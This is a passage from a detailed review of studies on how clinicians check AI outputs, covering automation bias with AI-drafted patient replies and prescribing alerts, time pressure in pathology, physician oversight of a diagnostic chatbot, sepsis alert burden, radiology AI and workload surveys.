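In a survey afterwards, 80% of the physicians (16 of 20) agreed that the drafts reduced their cognitive workload, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Nineteen of the 20 sent at least one message with an error in it, so at least 15 felt less burdened and also sent an error. This shows that clinicians can feel relieved while their checking fails. The workload item measured only agreement with a statement, not the size of the reduction.

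All the physicians worked with drafts, so the experiment can't show how many of the misses were due to the AI. A physician writing from scratch could also have mistaken the child's symptoms for a stomach bug, or given outdated vaccination advice from memory. The drafts may have made these mistakes more likely, but measuring the effect would require a second group of physicians to answer the same messages without drafts.

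The experiment also cannot show how physicians handle rare errors. Four of the 18 drafts were wrong, a rate of 22%, and few hospitals would keep software that made serious mistakes that often. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. If so, and if the experiments on rare targets are any guide, physicians would miss an even larger share of errors when only one draft in 100 was wrong. Testing this would take a lot of physicians' time. The 20 physicians had 80 chances between them to catch an error. At a rate of one in 100, they would have needed to review 8,000 drafts to get as many chances, which is nearly seven hours per physician at a minute per draft.

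### Missing and mistaken alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a much larger experiment that did compare people with and without help. On a simulated system, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree each prescribed medicines for nine hypothetical patients. Every case included one medicine that would harm the patient. A clinical pharmacist rated the error of prescribing it as potentially lethal in one case, serious in five and significant in three.

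In three of the cases, the system gave no alerts, and the students knew this. In another three, it correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In the remaining three, it failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. This design tests for both omission and commission errors.

| What the students did | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
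| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students had the information they needed to avoid these mistakes. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to double-check every alert. The students could open a standard drug reference from the prescribing screens and from the alerts, and the researchers instructed them to follow the reference if the two conflicted.

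Comparing the columns gives a rough idea of how accurate the alerts would have to be to do more good than harm. Suppose that a share q of cases had correct alerts, the rest had wrong ones, and students behaved as they did in the experiment. Alerts would reduce the number of dangerous prescriptions as long as:

$$8.3q + 77.8(1-q) < 49.1$$

This holds when q is above about 41%, so even a fairly unreliable system would prevent more dangerous prescriptions than it caused. The same calculation for safe medicines gives about 96%. Below that level, patients would go without necessary treatment more often than if there were no alerts. The thresholds differ because the students were already bad at spotting dangerous medicines but rarely withheld safe ones, so false warnings could worsen many more of their decisions about safe medicines. The calculation assumes that students would trust the alerts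 equally however accurate the system was, which is unlikely. They might check the alerts more closely if the system was usually wrong, and hardly check them if it was almost always right.

The researchers also tried to make the work harder. Simple cases had three medicines to prescribe and six pieces of information to consider, while complex ones had eight medicines and 17 pieces of information. In some of the simple cases, the system interrupted students while they were looking at drug information and made them calculate a dose. Neither change affected automation bias. When the alerts were wrong, students missed the dangerous medicine in 79.2% of uninterrupted simple cases, 79.3% of interrupted ones and 75.0% of complex cases.

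This is weak evidence that workload doesn't matter. Students without alerts missed about as many errors in simple cases as in complex ones (45.8% and 48.3%), so the complex cases may not have been much harder. After an interruption, students could see their half-finished order on the screen and had plenty of time to resume. The interruption occurred only if a student opened the drug information, and the researchers excluded cases in which it never happened, so the comparison omits some of the students who checked least.

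A second analysis of the same experiment, published in 2018, tested whether high cognitive load had caused the bias. Instead, students who made omission errors had experienced significantly lower load than those who didn't. The most likely explanation is that they checked less, as Lyell and colleagues later found in the same students. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that clinicians with low workload scores have enough capacity to check.

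The students had little prescribing experience, and only 5.8% had any training in electronic prescribing. Practising doctors would probably recognise more of the dangerous medicines without help, which would change every figure in the table.

### Ten seconds per image

A deadline is a more direct way to test what happens when clinicians are rushed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. In each round, a 10-second countdown ran for half the images.

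The researchers used errors from a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest, partly because some of those came from different collections than its training images. These errors are more realistic than planted ones, but researchers who use them can't choose which kinds to test.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold, the minimum share of tumour cells for one type of DNA test. If a pathologist puts a sample above the threshold when it is really below, doctors may trust a test result they shouldn't. The researchers counted how often participants were on the correct side when unaided but followed the AI to the wrong side.

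This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. There were 19 cases in the 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 in the 280 without it, so time pressure didn't lead people to follow more wrong suggestions in this experiment. But it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it.

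Both halves of that result are uncertain. With so few cases, a real change of about four percentage points in either direction could have gone unnoticed, which is large compared with a starting rate of 7%. The difference in severity is 8.4 points, but a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points lower to 21 points higher. Rosbach and colleagues didn't test either difference for statistical significance because there were too few cases.

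They had better evidence that people leaned more on the AI when rushed. For each image they calculated how far a participant had moved towards the AI's estimate:

$$R = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{first}|}{|\text{final} - \text{AI}| + |\text{final} - \text{first}|}$$

Someone who first answers 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, so R is 0.5. R averaged 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The difference was statistically significant but small. In this example, it would move the final answer from about 30% to 31%.

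Rosbach and colleagues note that it is generally rational to move about halfway towards advice that is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. They cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's advice. So a pathologist who relies more on the AI when there is less time may be making a sensible choice, which becomes harmful only when the AI is wrong.

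On average, the AI brought participants' estimates closer to the right answer. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. However, when participants followed the AI across the 25% threshold, they went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right only 29 times. Both results can hold because the error depends on how far an estimate is from the true figure, while the decision about the DNA test depends only on which side of 25% the estimate falls. If the true figure is 40%, moving an estimate from 80% to 60% halves the error but leaves the decision unchanged, while moving it from 27% to 23% adds only four points to the error but reverses the decision.

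The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right and those in which the participant was already wrong, so it understates how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. If, for example, the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in 140 of the 560 assessments, and participants had initially been right in 100 of those, the same 38 cases would mean that wrong advice overturned a correct judgement 38% of the time.

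Some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, and one who answers 27% today could easily answer 23% two weeks later. A control group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many estimates cross the threshold by chance.

The countdown is also an imperfect imitation of a busy day. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, an earlier account of the same experiment, that pathologists face a pile of specimens rather than a timer on each one. Pathologists normally make these estimates at a glance, so the 10-second limit may not have restricted them much. An extra minute might not have helped them check the AI either, since few people would count every cell. A deadline could matter far more for a draft reply,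 because the clinician can use the extra minute to open the patient's record.

Earlier experiments outside medicine had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. The studies that Bainbridge discussed conflicted in a similar way. The safest reading is that hurried reviewers give slightly more weight to what is on the screen, and that nobody has yet shown whether this makes clinicians accept more wrong outputs.

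### Physicians who oversee an AI's consultation

Checking a whole consultation is much more work than checking one number. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system that questions patients by text message but may not give them individual medical advice. It drafts a message to the patient and a note with possible diagnoses and a plan. A physician reads these next to the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

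Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario went to g-AMIE, to a primary care physician near the start of independent practice, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same rules. Twenty physicians with more experience then oversaw the results without knowing whether a person or the AI had conducted the consultation. Independent physicians rated the notes before and after editing. As in the pathology experiment, the errors occurred naturally.

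Overseeing g-AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier study, so differences between the studies could account for part of the saving. Overseers declined to send the message in 6.7% of scenarios. If each of those patients then needed a full consultation, the saving would fall to about a third.

The physicians' edits improved the diagnoses in four of 60 scenarios (6.7%), made them worse in 13 (21.7%) and left them unchanged in 43 (71.7%). When the same group of physicians edited notes by other clinicians, they improved the diagnoses in 12 scenarios with notes by physicians and 10 with notes by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

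The main reason may be that g-AMIE left them little to fix. By automated scoring, g-AMIE listed the correct diagnosis first in 49 of the 60 scenarios and somewhere on its list in 55, while the early-career physicians listed it first in only 32. In the formula above, this means e is small, so there are few errors to catch but many correct outputs to spoil. Regression to the mean could also make edits to g-AMIE's notes look worse, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge. Notes that raters score very highly the first time tend to score a little lower the second time, even if nobody has edited them.

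The raters may not always have been right, either. Across all three groups, overseers thought about 40% of the sections they reviewed contained something clinically significant to edit, but the raters saw no reliable improvement after the edits. Some overseers shortened notes or removed the explanation of a diagnosis, and raters may have marked them down for changes that a busy colleague would welcome. But raters also judged that overseers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's scenarios, which is hard to explain as a difference in taste.

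Edits did improve recommendations for follow-up, although they made recommendations for tests worse. Vedadi and colleagues report that overseers consistently corrected details that the AI had made up. The transcript was on the same screen, so overseers could compare each statement with what the patient had written. They had no such text to check a list of diagnoses against, so the result fits Lyell and Coiera's idea that reviewers do worse when an output is hard to verify.

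The experiment provides almost no data on workload, so the 40% saving in time doesn't show that effort fell by 40%. After it ended, seven of the overseers filled in a modified NASA-TLX from memory and gave interviews. Vedadi and colleagues don't report the scores, but they write that the physicians found editing mentally demanding, often because they were adapting each note for patients, other clinicians and billing. Overseeing g-AMIE also took slightly longer than overseeing the human clinicians, whose notes were shorter.

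All the researchers worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the system ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that Google has since replaced. A stronger model would presumably make fewer mistakes, giving overseers even fewer chances to improve on its diagnoses. The overseers had no special training for the task, and with practice they might change fewer correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

### Experience and the effort of checking

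Experience seems to make people less dependent on AI, though not immune to its mistakes. In the pathology experiment, participants with more years of practice shifted their estimates less towards the AI's, as did those who felt more confident when working unaided. But participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Their confidence may have come from the AI agreeing with them, or from having already adopted its answer. Either way, a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked the AI's answer. More than half of the participants had over 15 years of experience and only two had less than five, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

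*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compared junior and senior clinicians more directly. The system it tested, AICare, estimates a patient's risk from the health record. It charts how the risk has changed over time, lists the factors behind the estimate and lets the clinician open the data for each one. A language model adds a written recommendation. Sixteen clinicians who treat kidney disease or care for pregnant women assessed patients with and without AICare, in a balanced order.

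Overall workload on the NASA-TLX fell significantly with AICare (p = 0.023). The clinicians also became more confident in their diagnoses (p = 0.018), but their accuracy stayed about the same. With 16 participants, the study could have missed a moderate change in accuracy.

Total time didn't change reliably either, but senior and junior clinicians used the system differently. Seniors examined the underlying data significantly more often than juniors did, and they took slightly longer with AICare than without it. Zhu and colleagues call this "adversarial verification", meaning that the seniors looked for faults in the AI's reasoning. Juniors used the system mainly to organise their own analysis.

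These patterns suggest that how much a clinician benefits from the tool depends on experience. A junior doctor who doesn't know where to begin with years of test results may save a great deal of effort by starting from the AI's list of risk factors. A senior doctor who could have produced a similar list unaided has less to gain and spends some of the time saved on checking the list. If that is right, a fall in average workload could come mostly from the clinicians who check least. A clinician can examine the data at length and still accept a wrong answer, so planting errors in AICare's recommendations would show whether the seniors' extra checking catches more of them.

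## Alerts and image-reading AI in working hospitals

Clinicians in a controlled experiment usually deal with one AI output at a time and know that researchers are watching. In a working hospital, a warning may appear while a nurse is measuring out another patient's medicine, and a different program may raise an alert a minute later. Most patients do not have the disease the AI is designed to detect. Staff also use the same software for months, long enough to learn what errors it makes or to stop reading its output.

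Field studies show how clinicians work with AI in real hospitals, but they seldom establish what caused a change in workload. Hospitals rarely assign AI at random, so researchers mostly compare the months before it was introduced with the months after. Workload can also change over that period because experienced staff leave, infections vary with the season or the vendor updates the software. Researchers often don't know the right answer for every patient, so they tend to report time spent and workload ratings rather than how many errors clinicians missed.

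### A sepsis alert for children

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. It can kill within hours, but early on a child with sepsis can look much like one with an ordinary fever. In a study published in October 2025, Kandaswamy, Muthu and colleagues examined how an AI sepsis model affected staff at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta. Bang reports that the NASA-TLX workload score of the 40 clinicians and nurses in the study rose from 43 to 57. Staff also reported alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding after too many alerts.

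The study almost certainly examined live use rather than a simulation. Kandaswamy planned to measure workload and trust in a real emergency department because earlier evaluations had used laboratories and simulations. *Human Factors and Implementation Evaluation of Pediatric AI Sepsis Model*, a summary of the grant that appears to have paid for the study, describes this plan.

It is less clear what the two scores compare. Bang variously describes the study as mixed methods, a before-and-after study and a usability evaluation. If staff gave the higher ratings after treating children who had set off the alert, and the lower ones after treating other children, the whole rise could have come from the extra work of caring for sicker children. If the scores come from before and after the alert was introduced, a busier season could have contributed to the rise.

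Fourteen points is a large change. In Lukac's randomised trial, scribes lowered task load by only 8 to 10 points. Bang attributes the change to the burden of verifying alerts, but the study did not measure that burden directly. A successful alert also creates work besides checking, because staff have to gather, take blood, and start fluids and antibiotics sooner. Staff rated their trust in the software at 3.8 out of 5 on average, so they don't seem to have seen it as merely a nuisance.

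*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), published in the same journal issue and probably about the same alert, covers what happened to patients. At two emergency departments, an on-screen alert interrupted nurses and prompted staff to call a "huddle", a quick team discussion of the child's condition. The model predicted sepsis less well than its vendor had reported. After the alert was introduced, children with sepsis got their first dose of fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 31.8). The average wait for antibiotics fell from 112 minutes to 102, a borderline result.

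The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which was not a statistically significant change. The departments also recorded sepsis more often, in 0.34% of visits, up from 0.28%. If the alert led staff to recognise milder cases, the death rate among recorded cases would fall even if the alert saved nobody. Dividing deaths by all visits avoids this problem, and that rate hardly changed, from 16.8 to 15.7 per 100,000 visits.

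### Why most alerts are false

When few patients have a condition, even a fairly accurate alert can be wrong most of the time. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients (1%) have sepsis. A program with 80% sensitivity flags 80 of them and misses 20. With 90% specificity, it also flags 990 of the 9,900 patients without sepsis. Staff get 1,070 alerts, and about 12 of every 13 are false.

The share of alerts that are true is called the positive predictive value (PPV). With p as the share of patients who have the condition:

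$$\text{PPV} = \frac{p \times \text{sensitivity}}{p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

Fewer than 1% of children seen in emergency departments have sepsis. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* pooled results for 98 models and found an average sensitivity of 77% and specificity of 85%. If 0.34% of visits involved sepsis, a model with that accuracy would produce about 57 false alerts for each true one. A department that saw 200 children a day would get roughly 30 alerts daily, with a true one about every two days.

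This rough estimate is close to a result from a large data set. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* used health records from five US health systems to build and test models that predict sepsis in children. The models would prompt 45 to 68 evaluations for each true case, according to Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026), which says the data covered more than 1.6 million visits. The researchers calculated this ratio from past records, so no nurse had to respond to the alerts.

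Catching more cases would do little to improve the ratio of false to true alerts. If the average model in the pooled results caught every child with sepsis, it would still produce 44 false alerts for each true one. Raising specificity would help far more. At 77% sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 85% to about 97% to bring the ratio down to the 12 to 1 of the first example.

The share of alerts that are false also depends on what researchers count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays. The model recalculates a patient's risk during the stay, but researchers usually count each patient once, using the highest score before sepsis began. When Tuttle and colleagues counted every prediction separately, the positive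 predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that were correct, dropped from 14.5% to 4%. The 4% figure is closer to a nurse's experience if the system sends an alert every time the score is high, while 14.5% is closer if the hospital silences repeat alerts.

The table adds figures from *Transforming sepsis management*, a review that compares several sepsis models.

| Model | Share of alerts that are true | Alerts per true case |
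|---|---|---|
| Epic, original version, in Michigan | About 1% | About 109 |
| Epic, version 2, every prediction counted | 4% | 25 |
| Epic, version 2, each patient counted once | 14.5% | 7 |
| TREWS, from Johns Hopkins | About 27% | 4 |
| COMPOSER-LLM, early pilot | 32% to 36% | 3 |

The models are not directly comparable, because the hospitals had different patients and the researchers defined sepsis differently. But the range is wide enough that a finding about sepsis alerts from one hospital may not apply to another, since a nurse who checks four patients to find one with sepsis has a very different job from one who checks 100.

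A "false" alert can still be useful. A child with a racing heart and a fever may not have sepsis but may still need a doctor soon. A true alert can be useless if it comes too late. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the original Epic model's success at picking out high-risk patients fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture. The model had partly relied on signs that clinicians were already worried. Alerts based on those signs give clinicians more to read and dismiss, with little new information.

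### What staff do with the alerts

Staff who receive an alert have to decide both whether it is true and whether the usual response suits the patient. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a nurse named Hart whose patient had set off an AI sepsis alert. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. Hart refused, and they argued until a physician overheard and stepped in.

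Questioning the alert took Hart much more effort than following it would have. The alert might still have been right about the sepsis, so a study that counted only true and false alerts would miss this kind of checking.

Many alerts get no visible response. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's sepsis alerts in 2023. The effect on patients depends on which alerts staff acknowledged. If they could recognise the true ones at a glance, ignoring the rest may have done little harm, but if they chose at random, they ignored 87% of the true ones too. Staff may also have responded to some alerts they didn't acknowledge, because a nurse can read the warning and look at the patient without clicking to acknowledge it.

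Some hospitals have moved the work of handling alerts to other staff. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes how Duke University Hospital sent sepsis alerts to its rapid response nurses because it feared that alert fatigue would keep frontline staff from responding. A workload survey of only the frontline staff would miss the work this added for the rapid response nurses.

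Other evidence suggests that alerts don't have to feel burdensome. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) is a rare randomised trial in this field. Four children's emergency departments in Colorado began using an alert tool at different times over five 10-week periods. The tool predicted septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis. The researchers say in CU Anschutz's *3 Qs for QI* that the tool did not change patients' outcomes overall, but that clinicians saw it as an unobtrusive safety net. The hospitals had already been working to improve sepsis care for ten years, so the tool may have had little to add.

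Staff who had received alerts from COMPOSER, another sepsis model, viewed them fairly favourably. In *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm*, 77% of the 114 respondents were positive or neutral about the alerts' usefulness. That figure may overstate approval because it includes neutral responses, and because staff who ignored the alerts may not have answered the survey.

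Alerts may well be worth the extra work. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which sepsis alert systems in emergency departments were associated with 19% lower mortality (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Deaths per visit in the two children's departments don't show a benefit of that size, but about 50 deaths in each period are too few to rule one out.

### Longer readings of prostate scans

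There is less field evidence on image-reading AI. In a 2024 review of studies on AI and efficiency in medical imaging, Wenderott and colleagues found only three that addressed clinicians' workload and none that measured mental workload separately, according to Bang. A radiology department could therefore find almost nothing on how tiring a product was to use, even if it could learn a lot about the product's accuracy.

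The same group published one of the few studies that measured mental workload, also in 2024. At a German university hospital, they compared radiologists' work before and after the introduction of a program that marks suspicious areas on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the prostate. The study covered 91 cases. Bang reports that reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes (p = 0.02), while NASA-TLX scores did not change significantly (p = 0.51).

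A harder set of scans is unlikely to explain the whole increase. If simple scans take 12 minutes and complex ones 30, the share of complex scans would have had to rise from about 21% to 62% to raise the average that much. Unfamiliar software may have contributed, and the time might fall with practice. Bang mentions in one passage that the increase concerned complex cases, but the review's summary table omits that restriction.

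In a table, Bang cites the study as a warning that diagnostic AI may increase cognitive demands, but the workload scores don't support that. They also don't show that workload stayed the same, because a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. If the ratings did stay level, the radiologists worked at about the same intensity for 47% longer. Someone who read eight such scans a day would need almost an extra hour a day.

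Bang writes that diagnostic performance improved with the program, so the radiologists may have spent the extra seven minutes examining areas they would otherwise have passed over. The gain in accuracy may then justify the added time, but the department would still need more radiologist hours.

Several earlier studies of computer aids for prostate MRI found the opposite. *Abbreviated MR Protocols in Prostate MRI*, a 2022 review, describes work by Gaur and colleagues at several institutions in which a computer aid significantly shortened reporting time without reducing accuracy. Giannini's and Zhu's groups had similar results. These findings deserve as much weight as the German one, which came from a single department with no control group.

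One possible reason for the difference is that software in Gaur's study also outlined the prostate automatically, which takes time to do by hand. Software that only adds marks to a scan gives the radiologist more to look at without removing any earlier step. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* argues that AI which offers a second opinion does not reduce the number of scans a radiologist has to read. It proposes that AI report the scans it is most certain about and leave the others to radiologists.

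*Enhancing Radiologist Productivity with Artificial Intelligence in Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI)*, a 2025 review, describes a program that identifies normal breast scans and removes them from the radiologist's list, which cut the workload by 15.7%. Nobody checks the removed scans, and the program's area under the curve was 0.81, so some abnormal scans will go unread unless the cut-off is very cautious. A Swedish trial of breast screening took a middle course, using AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram.

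Bang's other two imaging studies contribute little. One found that a tool offering reference knowledge reduced radiology trainees' workload, but reported no figures. In the other, 12 trainee radiologists in Zambia used an AI that reads chest X-rays and rated their workload at 1.86 on a seven-point scale. That is low, but Bang gives no rating without the AI for comparison.

### Surveys that link AI to burnout

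Surveys can cover far more people than these small studies. A 2024 survey of radiologists in China linked AI use to burnout, but this does not prove that checking AI wears people out. Hospitals with too many scans and too few radiologists have the strongest reason to buy AI, and their staff would be more burnt out anyway.

A hypothetical example shows how large a gap this can create. Suppose 50% of 1,000 radiologists in busy hospitals are burnt out, compared with 30% of 1,000 in quiet hospitals, and AI has no effect on burnout. In the busy hospitals 70% of radiologists use AI, and in the quiet ones 30% do. A survey would find burnout in 44% of the AI users and 36% of the others, and this gap of eight percentage points would be due entirely to where they work.

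Researchers can adjust for workload if they measure it well, but two radiologists who read the same number of scans may have very different workloads. Exhausted radiologists may also choose to use AI for help. These explanations don't rule out AI also causing some burnout.

The association was reversed among primary care clinicians with an ambient scribe. In a study by Owens and colleagues, which Bang includes, heavy users of the DAX scribe scored 16.3 for disengagement from their work, compared with 18.4 for light users (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.4 to 3.8). The scribe may have kept clinicians engaged, or those who still cared about their work may have been more willing to learn new software.

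Newer surveys of nurses have the same limitation. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital in early 2025 and found that alert fatigue was the factor most strongly associated with an intention to override AI alerts. Fatigue may lead nurses to dismiss more alerts, but nurses who already consider the alerts worthless may also find them more tiring. The survey collected all its answers at one time, so it cannot show which came first, and it recorded only what nurses intended to do.

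Yu and Yang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Subjective Workload Among Clinical Nurses*, found that nurses who knew more about AI reported less time pressure and frustration, but found no robust association between AI knowledge and mental demand or effort. Teaching nurses about AI might therefore make their work feel less rushed and frustrating without making it less demanding, though nurses with calmer jobs may have had more time to learn about AI.

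Researchers would have to measure burnout before departments start using the software and follow the same people afterwards to determine the direction of causation. Ideally, the departments would start in a random order, as in the Colorado trial.

### Whether alerts add work and drafts replace it

The obvious explanation for the contrast between the sepsis alert and the scribes is that a scribe's draft replaces some of the writing a doctor already has to do for every visit, while the alert gives nurses a new task. Bang similarly hypothesizes that the burden of checking may explain why workload rose with some tools that issue alerts or mark images.

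Some decision support lowers workload, apparently by replacing work that clinicians would otherwise do. In an Australian simulation, which Bang also includes, 44 doctors and nurses rated their workload at 57.1 on the NASA-TLX when they used a digital aid for managing massive blood transfusions, compared with 64.5 when they used a paper version. They needed guidance either way, so the software replaced the paper. The mental health tool that Mircea and colleagues studied gathered information that clinicians would otherwise have collected themselves. It lowered their workload ratings from 3.9 to 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, equivalent to about 7 points on a 100-point scale.

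A third tool, a mobile guide for paediatricians, is harder to use as evidence because Bang's review is inconsistent about it. In its table, mental demand is 6.34 with the guide and 11.8 without it, but in the discussion Bang writes that the guide did not lower mental workload.

Drafts can also add work. Most messages in Mandal's study of draft replies received no response, so drafts for those messages gave staff more to read without saving them any writing. Some warnings, however, replace work. Emergency nurses interviewed for *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses* said that AI triage and risk warnings spared them repetitive basic tasks and made them less anxious about missing something. An alert may take a nurse a short time to read but prevent a much longer period of worry about a patient.

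So the type of output probably matters less than whether the AI lets the clinician stop doing another task. This also fits the prostate studies, in which reporting took less time with a program that outlined the organ and reading took longer with one that marked suspicious areas. However, this explanation was formed after the results were known, and the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

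The most important of those differences is that clinicians in the scribe studies had more choice. Most had volunteered, and they could leave the software off when they expected it to be a nuisance, whereas a nurse cannot decline an alert that interrupts the screen. People generally find work less burdensome when they control it, so the sepsis alert might have raised workload less if it had shown the prediction only when nurses asked for it.

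Hospitals could use a single sepsis model to test whether AI's effect on workload depends on whether it replaces a task. Many emergency nurses fill in a screening checklist for each patient. Some departments, chosen at random, would add the AI alert and keep the checklist, while others would replace the checklist with the AI's prediction. If the explanation is right, workload should rise in the first group and fall in the second, even though both use the same model and receive the same number of false alerts. The researchers would also have to count missed cases of sepsis, because nurses who no longer fill in the checklist may stop looking for the signs it lists.

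## Interface design: what makes checking easier or more accurate

The way a screen presents an AI output can make it easier or harder to check. In the sum at the start, a shorter draft reduces reading (r), a link to the source reduces the search for evidence (f), and a draft closer to the clinician's own wording reduces correction (k). But a change that saves effort can also make errors easier to miss, so designs need to be tested for both effort and accuracy. Most of the designs below have been tested for only one.

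### Fewer and shorter drafts

The simplest way to reduce checking is to have the AI generate fewer outputs. For example, the New York researchers propose drafting replies only for messages where a draft is likely to help, according to NYU Tandon's account of their study.

A rough calculation shows how likely that has to be. Suppose, as in the earlier example from that study, that a draft saves 24 seconds when staff use it and costs 27 seconds of reading when they don't. With p as the chance that they use it, a draft saves time on average if:

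$$24p > 27(1-p)$$

This requires p to be above about 53%. Staff used only about 19% of drafts, so drafting a reply to every message would take more time than it saves if they read every draft. If only some messages get drafts, staff might come to treat the others as unimportant and answer them late.

Shorter drafts contain fewer statements to verify. Guo and colleagues found that AI drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. In the New York study, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the health system refined its instructions to the software. Physicians favoured shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. These findings only describe preferences, though, and a draft may be short because it leaves out a warning. Shortening drafts probably makes false statements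 easier to catch but omissions more common, and counting how many drafts staff use would not detect either effect.

### Drafts closer to what clinicians write

A draft also takes less work if it resembles what the clinician would have written. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, studied this using 146,000 portal conversations from a rural health system. With a team of 13 primary care physicians and nurses, they identified eight themes in clinicians' replies, such as empathy, questions about symptoms and plans in case the patient gets worse. They then adapted AI models to those themes and compared the models' drafts with clinicians' own replies.

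Dartmouth, where the researchers work, says that tailoring drafts to each physician's writing style raised accuracy by 33% and cut editing by 26%. Both figures come from comparing texts. The researchers did not time clinicians, which Dartmouth lists as future work. The paper doesn't support the claim that drafts were tailored to each physician. The researchers adapted the models to clinicians as a group, and they name adapting them to each clinician as the next step.

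Their score combines two shares: how much of the draft the clinician could keep (precision) and how much of the clinician's reply was already in the draft (recall). If the draft has d sentences, the clinician's reply has n, and m of them match, the score is:

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{d+n} = 1 - \frac{(d-m)+(n-m)}{d+n}$$

The 33% is a relative gain in this score. The researchers' training method raised the average score of three small models from 0.10 to 0.14 on one test set and from 0.16 to 0.20 on another. The 26% is the score of a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt that described the themes. Gemini scored 0.23 without that prompt and 0.26 with it, so the tailoring added little. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, another large model, fell from 0.25 to 0.22 with the prompt.

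The 26% reduction is relative to deleting the whole draft and then writing the whole reply, as the right-hand side of the formula shows, but a clinician without AI has no draft to delete. Gemini's precision was 0.20 and its recall 0.43. At those rates, a clinician who wants to send ten sentences would get a draft of about 21, keep four, delete 17 and write six. That is 23 changes, compared with writing ten sentences from scratch. Deleting a sentence is much easier than writing one, so the draft could still help, but the clinician has to read all 21 sentences to know which to delete.

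A good draft can still get a low score. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored only 0.24. Clinicians differ so much in what they write that a model trained on all of them may never closely match any one of them, which is the best argument for tailoring drafts to individuals.

The study's most useful finding for safety may be that the small models' drafts rarely included questions about symptoms before adaptation. Only 2% did, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies, while 89% offered a medical assessment, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. After adaptation, 29% of drafts included questions about symptoms and 28% offered an assessment. In one case Dartmouth describes, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medicine might require some change in diet, but the physician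 asked whether she could be pregnant. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, raters also marked information gathering as a limitation in 37% of 139 AI replies to general messages. Clinicians find omissions the hardest errors to notice, so a model that drafts more of the right questions could spare them some of these errors.

### Editing in sections, with the evidence alongside

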